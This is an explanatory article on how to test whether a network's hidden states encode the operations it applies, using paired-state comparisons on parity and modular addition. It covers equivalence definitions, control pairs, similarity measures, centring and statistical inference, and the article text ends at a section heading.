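# Do Neural Network Hidden States Encode the Operations They Apply? Testing by Comparing Paired States

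## What would it mean for a hidden state to encode an operation?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes vectors, or lists of numbers, whose meanings nobody sets in advance. The vector at a given layer and input position is called a hidden state. A network can be trained to add numbers, follow the moves of a board game or process a program. Researchers want to know whether its hidden states reflect what the additions, moves and instructions do, or only what the input looks like.

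One way to find out is to compare hidden states in pairs. The experimenter gives a network two equivalent inputs that differ in form, such as 3+5 and 5+3, and measures whether their hidden states are closer together than those of a suitable control pair. "Paired-state proximity analysis" is a descriptive name for this family of tests, and papers use other names for their own versions and for related tests. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure "homomorphism error", the gap between the hidden state of a combined expression and the state predicted from its parts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, score "sequence compression", which compares a model's outputs, not its hidden states, after two input sequences.

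Parity is about the smallest task on which the question makes sense. A network receives a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and has to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on this task. A recurrent network carries a hidden state forward and updates it at every symbol:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),  y_t = g(h_t)

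Here x_t is the new symbol, f is the update rule, and g turns the hidden state into the answer y_t. Training sets f and g, which then stay the same at every step.

An operation is a rule that turns one state or value into another. The parity task has two states, even and odd, and two operations. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it alone. The semantics of an operation is the function from starting states to resulting states. This usage comes from the theory of programming languages, where operational semantics treats the meaning of an instruction as the change it makes to the contents of memory, as Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) explain in *How could Neural Networks understand Programs?* A computation path is the sequence of operations that leads to a state. The strings 11 and 00 are different but equivalent paths because both lead to the same state, even.

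### Result, identity, update

"The hidden state encodes the operation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Encoding an operation can mean encoding its result. For example, after a network that tracks parity reads 11, its hidden state would encode "even". The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from hidden states and tested on new inputs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no access to the board. A two-layer probe recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add the condition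 that no equally simple function of the raw input should recover the property, because then it was already available in the data. Parity meets this condition for a linear probe because no linear function of the input bits separates odd strings from even ones when there are two or more bits. A linear probe that recovers parity from the hidden state has therefore found something that the network computed.

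A flexible probe provides weaker evidence because it could learn to compute the parity itself from a hidden state that stored only the bits. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists this kind of reconstruction among the possible explanations for any successful readout. Interventions help by testing whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. In the Othello work, the experimenters altered hidden states until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, then checked whether the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

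The phrase can also mean that the hidden state encodes which operation the network is applying. The strings 11 and 00 end in the same state, but the last step is a flip for 11 and a non-flip for 00, so a probe that tells them apart has detected something about the step. However, the probe could do this by detecting only the last symbol of the input. It is harder to show that the hidden state represents what the symbol does and doesn't just record the symbol.

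*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tests for that difference in a transformer trained to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid. A probe could read the robot's situation partway through a program from the hidden states. But the hidden states might have held only a "syntactic record", a list of the inputs and instructions so far, which the probe had learned to interpret. So Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions (in one version "turn right" moves the robot forward), traced the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes on the old hidden states. If the hidden states held only a record, the probes should do equally well under any set of meanings. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1% under the true meanings, 76.7% when left and right were swapped, and 66.7% under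 the more drastic reassignment. These results count against a pure record, but they don't rule out that the hidden states partly hold one, and with a more capable probe the drastic reassignment lowered the score by only about six points.

Finally, encoding an operation can mean that the change from one hidden state to the next behaves like the operation. This requires more than being able to read the operation's result from the hidden state. *Before the Choice* points out that a network may represent the current board without representing the boards that would follow from moves it does not make. The evidence has to be an action map, with one function per operation that predicts the next hidden state from the current one, and the map has to work on states that were not used to fit it. The functions also have to compose correctly, so applying the one for a flip twice should return the original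 hidden state.

A readable result does not guarantee any of this. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) trained a small image network to report the position, orientation and size of a shape, which it did almost perfectly. Serval then fitted separate maps for enlarging and shifting the shape, and scored how well the two maps together predicted the difference made by the order of the operations. On a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than predicting no difference, the score fell from 0.74 in the first layer to −0.85 in the last. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. At one layer, a probe could read the contents of a container from the hidden states, and altering those states changed the answer, yet the fitted maps for filling and emptying the container did not compose.

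Measuring the distance between paired hidden states mainly tests whether they encode the result of the operations. If 11 and 00 produce nearly the same vector and 10 produces a different one, the network has kept the parity and discarded the sequence of operations that led to it. Encoding the last operation tends to move paired states apart, because equivalent sequences often end in different operations. A network that encodes both the result and the last operation could therefore score worse than one that encodes only the result.

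### When two histories count as equivalent

So far "the same state" has rested on intuition. John Myhill and Anil Nerode supplied an exact definition in the 1950s. Two histories u and v are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same outcome after both:

u ≡ v if and only if, for every string z, outcome(uz) = outcome(vz)

Here uz is the history u followed by the continuation z, and z may be empty.

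Take the strings 11, 00 and 10, and let z be any continuation with k ones. Then 11z contains k+2 ones and 00z contains k. These two numbers are always both odd or both even, so 11 and 00 are equivalent. The string 10z contains k+1 ones, so it always gives the opposite answer. A single continuation is enough to separate 10 from the others, and the empty one does so. Every other string is equivalent either to 11 and 00 or to 10, so there are two classes. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest finite automaton for the task (an automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them).

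Parity is unusual because the immediate answer reveals the state. In most tasks, two different states can agree on the next step and diverge much later. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, picks a legal move in more than 99% of states. An experimenter who checks only the next output will treat many different states as one, which is why the definition says "every continuation".

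A linear probe can recover a location from a model's hidden states even when the model treats equivalent routes to that location differently. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan, and a linear probe on the hidden states recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99% of cases. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the models should have allowed the same onward directions. They scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on this comparison, where 1 is perfect.

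Equivalence is always relative to a set of tasks. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two world states as equivalent when the tasks in question do not distinguish them. If the network also had to name the last symbol, 11 and 00 would no longer be equivalent. The same problem arises for language models. The sums 3+5 and 5+3 have the same answer, but a model that predicts text may later have to repeat the question, which requires keeping them distinct. A model that represents them differently may still have learned that addition is commutative.

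### The structure-preservation condition

The idea that hidden states should change as the world changes has a compact form:

h(a·s) = A_a(h(s))

Hidden states encode an operation a if carrying out a in the world and then taking the hidden state gives the same vector as taking the hidden state first and then applying a map that corresponds to a. In symbols, h(a·s) = A_a(h(s)), where s is a world state, a·s is the state after the operation, h(s) is the hidden state for s, and A_a is the map on hidden states. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) states this condition for symmetries of a world, and *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) states an approximate version for how image networks respond to flips and rotations.

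Both works note that the condition can be almost trivial to meet. If h gives every world state its own vector, a suitable A_a always exists. It looks up which state the vector belongs to, applies the operation, and returns the vector of the new state. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore want the map to be simple, for example linear, and the same for every input. For parity, even this is easy to satisfy. If e and o are the vectors for even and odd, the map A_1(x) = e + o − x swaps them, whatever the two vectors are. A network that gives every state the same vector also meets the condition, with the identity map. The condition is a meaningful test only if the task has more states than parity and someone checks that inequivalent states have different vectors.

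The condition treats h as a function of the world state, but a real network receives a history. If the histories 11 and 00, which both lead to the even state, produce different vectors, then h(even) is undefined. One could write the condition for histories instead, as h(ua) = A_a(h(u)), but a recurrent network satisfies that version by construction, because its update rule f(·, a) is the map A_a. For such a network, the substantive question is whether different histories of the same state produce the same vector, which is what a proximity test measures. Trained networks rarely produce exactly equal vectors, so the test compares these pairs with control pairs under a chosen measure of distance.

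### The rival hypothesis

Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe a common objection to the whole idea of internal states that track a world. A network might do well by memorising surface statistics, correlations among tokens that involve no model of the process behind them. Applied to hidden states, the hypothesis is that they follow features of the input's form, such as which tokens it contains, their order and its length. The three parity strings pull the two hypotheses apart:

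| Pair | Matching symbols | Parity | Distance if hidden states follow parity | Distance if they follow form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 00 | none | same | small | large |
| 11 and 10 | the first | different | large | smaller |
| 00 and 10 | the last | different | large | smaller |

Many pairs cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. The strings 01 and 10 have the same parity, but they also contain the same symbols, so both hypotheses predict that their hidden states will be close. The same problem arises with 3+5 and 5+3, which share both tokens and value. The closeness of their states is weak evidence until it is compared with the closeness of states for expressions that have the same tokens but different values, such as 5−3 and 3−5.

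The two hypotheses are not the only possibilities. A hidden state could instead store the running count of 1s, which would place 00 at 0, 10 at 1 and 11 at 2. The equivalent pair, 00 and 11, would then be the farthest apart. But the count determines the parity, so a nonlinear output rule could still produce the right answer. Such a network would fail the proximity test even though its hidden state encodes the result.

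### What equal hidden states guarantee

In a recurrent network of the kind above, two histories that produce the same hidden state lead to the same behaviour on the same later inputs. If 11 and 00 produce the same vector, the next symbol takes both to the same new vector, because f receives the same inputs, and this repeats for the rest of the string. Histories that need different answers, such as 11 and 10, must therefore produce different vectors if the network is to get both right. Nearly equal vectors give a weaker guarantee, because the update rule may magnify a small difference over many steps.

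Equal hidden states are not necessary, though. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from a trained network by treating hidden states that coincide as one state. The automaton had far more than the two states that parity requires. Merging the redundant states by a standard procedure produced the two-state automaton, so the network had several vectors for "even" and used them all correctly.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, weaken the guarantee. Their hidden states form a grid, with one vector for each layer and input position, and attention lets each vector draw on those at earlier positions in the layer below. Suppose that 11 and 00 gave the same vector at the second position in some middle layer. The vectors at the first position could still differ, and the next layer can use them, so even the immediate answer might differ. Li, Hopkins and colleagues allowed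 for this in their Othello interventions. They expected a change at a single layer to have little effect, because later layers would bring in unaltered information from earlier moves, so they altered the last position's hidden state at every layer from a chosen starting point upward.

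## How do you run a paired-state proximity test?

Addition modulo 5 is a convenient task for illustrating the test. It works like ordinary addition, except that only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3+4 gives 2. There are 25 possible sums, and each of the five answers comes from five of them. Suppose an experimenter has trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 5 to read an expression such as "1+3=" and predict the answer. The experimenter wants to know whether the transformer's hidden states reflect the commutativity of addition, the rule that a+b equals b+a.

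### Choosing the equivalence

The experimenter first decides which inputs count as equivalent. If all sums with the same answer count, then 1+3, 3+1, 0+4, 4+0 and 2+2 form one class, and the test checks whether hidden states encode the result. If only swapped sums count, then 1+3 is paired only with 3+1, and the other sums that make 4 become controls. The narrower definition is the right one for testing commutativity, because a network could place the hidden states of all five sums close together just by computing the answer.

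The network may also treat more states as equivalent than the experimenter does. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers to track the combined effect of a series of operations. In one task there were 12 possible states, which fall into three classes of four. From the 17th step onward, a model picked the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. A proximity test on such a network would succeed if the two states in each control pair came from different classes and fail if they came from the same class. Running the test with both kinds of control pair shows how finely the network distinguishes states.

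### Building the pairs

The rule under test determines how to make equivalent pairs. For commutativity, the experimenter swaps the operands, the numbers on either side of the sign. The experimenter excludes sums such as 2+2, because swapping their operands changes nothing and their similarity is 1 by construction. That leaves ten swapped pairs. Longer sums give more pairs because their terms can be reordered in more ways. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lin and Wu, 2024) used many reorderings of six-term sums, and also made equivalent expressions by inserting a zero. A zero makes the expression longer, so the controls for those pairs need the same difference in length.

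Control pairs are harder to get right, because a hidden state can retain traces of almost anything in the input. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, wrote sets of ten word problems that differed only in one digit, and trained a probe to read that digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. After Merin subtracted each set's average state, the probe was right 79 to 88% of the time on average in three of the models. It could also recover a colour word from an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly. Every token that Merin varied left such a trace, so two expressions with the same tokens will tend to have similar hidden states whether or not the network has computed anything from them.

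Each control pair holds some of these influences constant and leaves others free:

| Control for the pair 1+3 and 3+1 | What it has in common with that pair | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1+3 and 0+4 | same answer within the pair | shared operands |
| 1−3 and 3−1 | same operands, reversed | shared answer; differences between addition and subtraction |
| 1+3 and 0+2 | only the operation | shared answer; shared operands |
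| 1+3 and a request to repeat "4" | same number to produce | shared operands; wording of the prompt |

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used pairs with the same answer as controls for swapped pairs. This rules out the shared answer as the explanation for proximity, but not the shared operands. In modular addition, two different sums with the same answer never share an operand unless one is the swap of the other. For example, if 1+x equals 1+3, then x is 3. A swapped pair therefore always has more tokens in common than its same-answer control.

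Chang and colleagues kept the operands and changed the operator. They trained one network on addition and on operators for which order matters, including one that returns the left-hand term. Then they measured how far the hidden states spread out when the terms swapped places, and compared the spread under addition with the spread under the other operators. They did this to guard against a trivial solution in which the network ignores the positions of the terms. Such a network would produce nearby hidden states for 1+3 and 3+1, but also for 1−3 and 3−1.

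The control in the last row of the table separates computing a number from preparing to produce it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares hidden states from arithmetic problems with states from prompts to repeat a number. It uses representational similarity analysis, which correlates the pairwise distances within one set of states with those within another. The correlation was 0.633 between two sets of arithmetic states and 0.518 between repetition and arithmetic states. Much of the structure shared by sums with the same answer is therefore present without any arithmetic.

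### Fixing the layer and position

The experimenter should choose the layer and token position before seeing the results. For the sums, the "=" sign is the obvious position because the network predicts the answer there. The sign is also the same in every expression, so before the first attention layer its vector is identical for all inputs, and every pair has a similarity of 1. Any difference in later layers comes from information that attention has brought in from the other tokens.

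The alternative is to average the hidden states over all the tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) does this to compare translations of the same prompt, which rarely have the same number of tokens, so their positions don't correspond. Averaging is a bad idea for swapped sums like 1+3 and 3+1 because they contain the same tokens, so their averages can be identical in the input layer, before the network has computed anything.

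The test can fail if you compare the wrong vectors. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward much as a recurrent network does. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The average similarity was 0.453 when the vectors were instead averages of the same network's token outputs.

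Choosing a layer is harder, because nobody knows in advance where the network finishes its computation. You can pick the layer using one set of networks and run the test on another, or test every layer and correct for the number of tests. Either way, the comparison has to be with control pairs at the same layer, not with a fixed number, because the starting similarity between paired inputs depends on the architecture, as Kvinge and colleagues point out. Their transformers use the same vector for a number whether it is the left or right operand, apart from information about position. Their multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers without attention) have separate input units for the left and right operands, so 1+3 and 3+1 start with a cosine similarity of 0.

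### Measuring closeness

For two hidden states u and v with coordinates u_k and v_k, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / ( √(Σ_k u_k²) · √(Σ_k v_k²) )

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths, which is an advantage if length reflects something irrelevant. The Euclidean distance is

d(u, v) = √( Σ_k (u_k − v_k)² )

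Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, and it depends on the lengths of the vectors. If addition produced longer vectors than subtraction, the distances between addition states would be larger for that reason alone. When all vectors have length 1, d² = 2 − 2cos, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically.

Neither number means much until the experimenter compares it with others. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of inputs whose closest other hidden state belongs to an equivalent input:

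NN = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[ the nearest neighbour of i is equivalent to i ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The measure is easy to interpret, but its chance level depends on which equivalence is tested. Among the 25 sums, a randomly chosen neighbour has the same answer with probability 4/24, or 17%, and is the swapped partner with probability 1/24, or 4%. The measure also gives no credit when a partner is the second-nearest neighbour.

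The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses all the pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen equivalent pair is more similar than a randomly chosen control pair, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (1 / |E||C|) · Σ_{e∈E} Σ_{c∈C} ( 1[s_e > s_c] + ½ · 1[s_e = s_c] )

E is the set of equivalent pairs, C is the set of control pairs, and s is the similarity of a pair. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the similarities perfectly separate equivalent pairs from controls. The score depends only on the order of the similarities, so a network whose pairs all have similarities above 0.9 can score as well as one whose similarities are spread between 0 and 1.

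The AUROC mixes pairs from different regions of the space. Suppose 1+3 has a similarity of 0.6 to its partner and 0.5 to its control, while 2+4 has 0.9 to its partner and 0.8 to its control. Both are more similar to their partners than to their controls, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because it also compares the first partner's 0.6 with the second control's 0.8. Speech researchers avoid this with the ABX test, which *fastabx* implements. *fastabx* (2025) defines the score as the probability that an item x is closer to an item a of its own category than to an item b of another category. Other attributes, such as the speaker, can be held constant or deliberately varied. With matched triplets, the network in the example would score 1. *Evaluating the reliability of acoustic speech embeddings* (2020) compares this triplet test with a "same-different" test, which applies one distance threshold to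 all pairs and is therefore more like the AUROC. Triplets test whether partners are close relative to their surroundings, while the AUROC is better for the stricter question of whether a single cut-off would pick out the equivalent pairs.

All of these scores have a maximum, so if swapped pairs and same-answer pairs both reach an AUROC of 1 against random pairs, you can't tell from the scores which are closer. Merin ran into a similar problem with an early test that compared how accurately a probe could read a+b and a−b from hidden states. The test failed to detect a value that the model was about to write. The probe could read even random functions of the two operands with 99 to 100% accuracy, so the right function could not score noticeably higher. Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variance that each function explained, which worked on fresh cases where the answer was known.

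### Centring and scaling

Raw cosine similarities are often high for all pairs. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 in the six language models for which they give details. This baseline varies with the model and the choice of vector. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last hidden states of different prompts have an average similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A similarity of 0.85 would therefore be striking in the Llama model but ordinary in the Pythia model.

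One cause is a component that all the vectors share, which can hide how they differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) have a dot product of 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. If every hidden state at this layer contains the component (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1.

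Centring means subtracting the average hidden state from each state, and that average must come from a broad set of inputs. If the experimenter averaged only the pair being compared, the cosine similarity of any two distinct vectors would be −1, because two points always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. Holmström and colleagues use the average over all tokens and languages at a given layer. For the sums, the average over all 25 would be enough. Euclidean distance needs no centring, since subtracting the same vector from both states leaves their difference unchanged.

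Centring does not help when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) separates these two problems by using average cosine similarity to measure how far vectors point in a common direction and IsoScore to measure how evenly their variance is spread over the dimensions. Uneven spread is common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that every transformer examined has a handful of dimensions with magnitudes 10 to 100 times the median.

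This matters if, in the example, the first coordinate is instead 10 for half the inputs and −10 for the other half, for some reason unrelated to the sum. Its average is then zero, so centring leaves (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, 10 for the first and 1 for the second, gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Their similarity is 0 because the agreement in the first coordinate and the disagreement in the second now count equally.

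In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when such corrections are worth making. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, checking the scores against labels for which sentences are alike. In models whose variance was well spread across directions, no measure beat cosine by more than a trivial margin. In models where a few directions dominated, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. A measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates achieved most of that gain. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine's performance recovered and the other measures lost nearly all of their advantage.

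Removing the directions with the most variance also deletes whatever else they contain, as Parupudi notes. In a network trained only on modular arithmetic, those directions might well encode the answer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is gentler, but it amplifies coordinates that contain only noise. It seems safest to report the raw, centred and scaled results together, and to be suspicious of an effect that appears in only one of them.

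### Working out the contrast

The similarities in the table are invented for illustration. Each represents an average over all pairs of its type, at one layer of one network, and the pair shown is one example.

| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same operands | 1+3 and 3+1: 0.92 | 1−3 and 3−1: 0.76 |
| Different operands | 1+3 and 0+4: 0.85 | 1+3 and 0+2: 0.70 |

Modulo 5, the first three sums in the table all give 4, and 0+2 gives 2. The top right cell needs a different operation, here subtraction, because swapping the numbers in a sum never changes the answer. The difference 1−3 is −2, which is 3 modulo 5, while 3−1 is 2.

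A comparison of swapped pairs with unrelated pairs gives 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22, which looks like a large effect of commutativity. Using same-answer pairs as the control reduces it to 0.07. But swapped pairs also share their operands, and the right-hand column provides an estimate of what that is worth: 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06. Having the same answer is worth 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. If the two effects add, a pair with the same operands and the same answer should have a similarity of

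0.70 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.91

The network could reach 0.91 just by computing the right answers and retaining the operands, with no other trace of commutativity. That leaves only 0.01 of the 0.92 to explain, so the score is no evidence for anything more. The small difference doesn't show that the network lacks the rule, though, since a network that applied it perfectly might store only the answer.

The calculation assumes that the effects add on the scale of cosine similarity, but there is no strong reason why they should. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the effects may shrink as similarity approaches 1. They might instead multiply the dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the similarity. In that case, sharing the answer halves the dissimilarity, from 0.30 to 0.15, and sharing the operands reduces it by a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.24. Sharing both would give a dissimilarity of 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, so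 the expected similarity would be 0.88 and the leftover would grow from 0.01 to 0.04.

Networks can also produce a leftover even when the task doesn't require one. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits hidden states into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction specific to the combination. The paper trains small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class contribute separately, with no interaction to learn. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, still had a detectable interaction in 45% of the runs, compared with about 5% expected from noise alone. These interactions were tiny, but a leftover of 0.01 is also small enough that it could have arisen this way.

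The experimenter can use simulation to set a sensible threshold. Merin generated 420 sets of synthetic hidden states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic nonlinear mixture of them, but no term for the value under test. The highest score was 0.19, and Merin required a real network to exceed 0.30. For the sums, the experimenter could build vectors from the operands, the answer and random mixing, then measure how large the leftover is without any contribution from commutativity.

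The other assumption is that addition and subtraction have the same baseline. The estimated effect of sharing operands, 0.06, is a similarity between two differences (0.76) minus a similarity between two sums (0.70). If expressions with a minus sign are generally less alike, that estimate is too low. The conclusion about commutativity therefore depends on the similarity of unrelated differences, such as 1−3 and 0−4, which the table doesn't include. If that similarity were 0.64, sharing operands would add 0.12, the expected similarity would be 0.97, and the swapped sums would be less similar than expected. If it were 0.74, the expected similarity would be 0.87, and the swapped sums would exceed it by 0.05.

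Merin uses two matched sets of problems that differ only in the operation. On addition problems, Merin measures how much better a+b accounts for the hidden states than a−b does, and on subtraction problems, how much better a−b accounts for them than a+b does. Averaging the two results cancels any fixed bias toward one function.

The distance between the answers also needs to match across pairs. In the example, 1−3 and 3−1 give 3 and 2, which are neighbours, while 1+3 and 0+2 give 4 and 2, which are two steps apart. If the network places neighbouring numbers close together, some of the 0.06 comes from this difference in distance rather than from the operands.

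### What counts as one observation

The 25 sums form 300 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so a standard t-test on them would exaggerate the certainty of the result. The state for 1+3 belongs to 24 of the pairs, so if it is unusual, 24 similarities shift together. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, make the same point about comparisons of brain activity, where each new stimulus adds a row of distances.

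A permutation test deals with this by shuffling items rather than pairs. *Local White Matter Architecture Defines Functional Brain Dynamics* (2018) describes a variant of the Mantel test in which the experimenter randomly reassigns the item labels, recomputes the statistic from the whole distance table, and repeats this many times. All the similarities involving 1+3 then move together in the shuffled data, as they do in the real data.

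The shuffle should exchange only labels that would be interchangeable if the hypothesized effect did not exist. Shuffling all 25 sums freely tests the null hypothesis that the hidden states are unrelated to the inputs, and any trace of a shared operand would be enough to reject it. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives an example from networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a physical quantity across grid points destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed the test easily, whether or not the network had learned it. Holmström and colleagues handled a related problem by adding a test that shuffled scores only within each model family, so that differences between families could not produce the result.

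For the swapped sums, a suitable shuffle pairs only sums with the same answer. Four of the sums that make 4 have two different operands: 1+3, 3+1, 0+4 and 4+0. They can be divided into two pairs in three ways, one of which matches each sum with its swapped partner. With five such answers, there are 3⁵ = 243 pairings. If the true pairing has the highest average similarity, the p-value is 1/243, or 0.004. That result would show that swapped partners are closer than other sums with the same answer. It wouldn't separate commutativity from shared operands, so the experimenter still needs the subtraction control.

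### Networks as replicates

A p-value from one network applies only to that network. That is enough for a claim about a particular model, such as a published language model, but not for a claim about what training on addition produces, because another training run might turn out differently. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies all fell between 84.4 and 85.9%, yet in the deeper layers, the pairwise distances between images in one network accounted for as little as 44% of the variance of those in another. Mehrer and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to base inferences on groups of networks.

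Neuroscientists make the same distinction between measurements and subjects. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends testing across at least 12 subjects to draw conclusions about a population, and offers shuffling the stimulus labels as an alternative for conclusions only about the subjects tested. In a study of training, each separately trained network is a subject. Testing more sums or pairs makes the estimate for each network more precise but doesn't increase the number of subjects.

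The experimenter therefore reduces each network to a single number, such as the leftover from the previous calculation, and tests those numbers. Suppose five networks give leftovers of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02 (also invented), with an average of 0.01. If there is no effect and the errors are symmetric around zero, each number was equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and 6 of them give an average of at least 0.01. The one-sided p-value is 6/32, or 0.19, so the result is compatible with chance. The lowest p-value possible with five networks is 1/32, or 0.03, which requires all five leftovers to be positive, and with ten networks the minimum is about 0.001.

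When the expressions are a sample, as with sums of large numbers or sentences, the result can vary with the expressions as well as the networks. Schütt and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the data with replacement. They show that naively resampling subjects and stimuli together counts the measurement noise three times, and they provide a correction. Addition modulo 5 avoids this complication because its 25 sums are the complete set of expressions.

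Testing several layers requires a further adjustment, because with 12 layers and a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive would be 46% if the layers were independent. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021), a study of brain responses to words, has the same problem because it tests many moments in time. It joins neighbouring significant moments into clusters, shuffles at the level of whole subjects, and compares each observed cluster with the largest clusters from the shuffled data. For layers, a simpler version is to flip the sign of a network's results at all layers at once, record the largest layer average, and repeat this for every combination of signs across networks. A layer counts as significant only if its average exceeds 95% of those maxima.

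### Untrained networks and held-out elements

An untrained network with random weights also gives similar vectors to inputs with the same tokens. It is therefore a useful baseline for how much closeness comes from the architecture alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found emotional responses in a dead fish. One of its experiments trains probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The same comparison works for proximity. With B untrained networks,

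p = (1 + the number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible value is 1/(B+1), so 20 untrained networks are barely enough for a threshold of 0.05.

Which weights to randomise depends on the question. Randomising all of them shows what training contributed in total. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports a test that kept a model's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, so most of what a probe found in later layers was already in the token vectors.

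Even a clear difference from an untrained network shows only that training changed the hidden states, possibly for reasons unrelated to the rule. *PhysSAE* therefore also uses networks trained on other equations as baselines. For the sums, the experimenter could train a network of the same design on a scrambled table, in which a∗b and b∗a have unrelated answers. That network would have to learn to use the same tokens but would have no commutativity to learn. Chang and colleagues instead included an operator whose answers were random but did not depend on the order of the terms, so that the network could learn commutativity without being able to calculate.

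These baselines don't show whether the network has learned a rule or memorised the table. If training included both 1+3=4 and 3+1=4, their hidden states may be close because the network learned the same output for each. Chang and colleagues kept some reorderings of a sum out of training but included at least one other, so the network could get the held-out ones right by applying commutativity. Kvinge and colleagues went further and removed every expression that contained a chosen number. If that number is 3, the network has had no training on what the token "3" stands for, so it cannot have learned that 1+3 is 4. If its hidden states for 1+3 and 3+1 are still closer together than those for 1−3 and 3−1, a memorised answer cannot be the reason.

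## Do networks place expressions closer when an algebraic law makes them equal?

Researchers have mostly tested commutativity and the identity law, which makes a+0 equal to a. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues reasoned that a large language model with an internal notion of commutativity might give a+b and b+a similar hidden states, which they compared by cosine similarity. They also looked for other mathematical structure, with mixed results. The models stored a lot of information about the numbers, such as the divisibility of a and b in a×b, and sometimes reproduced a known geometry, such as a patch of the plane. But these representations tended to be local and lacked robustness.

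A language model's training data contain so much arithmetic that it is hard to tell which sums the model has memorised. Small networks trained from scratch allow cleaner tests because the experimenter chooses their training sums.

### Swapped sums in small networks

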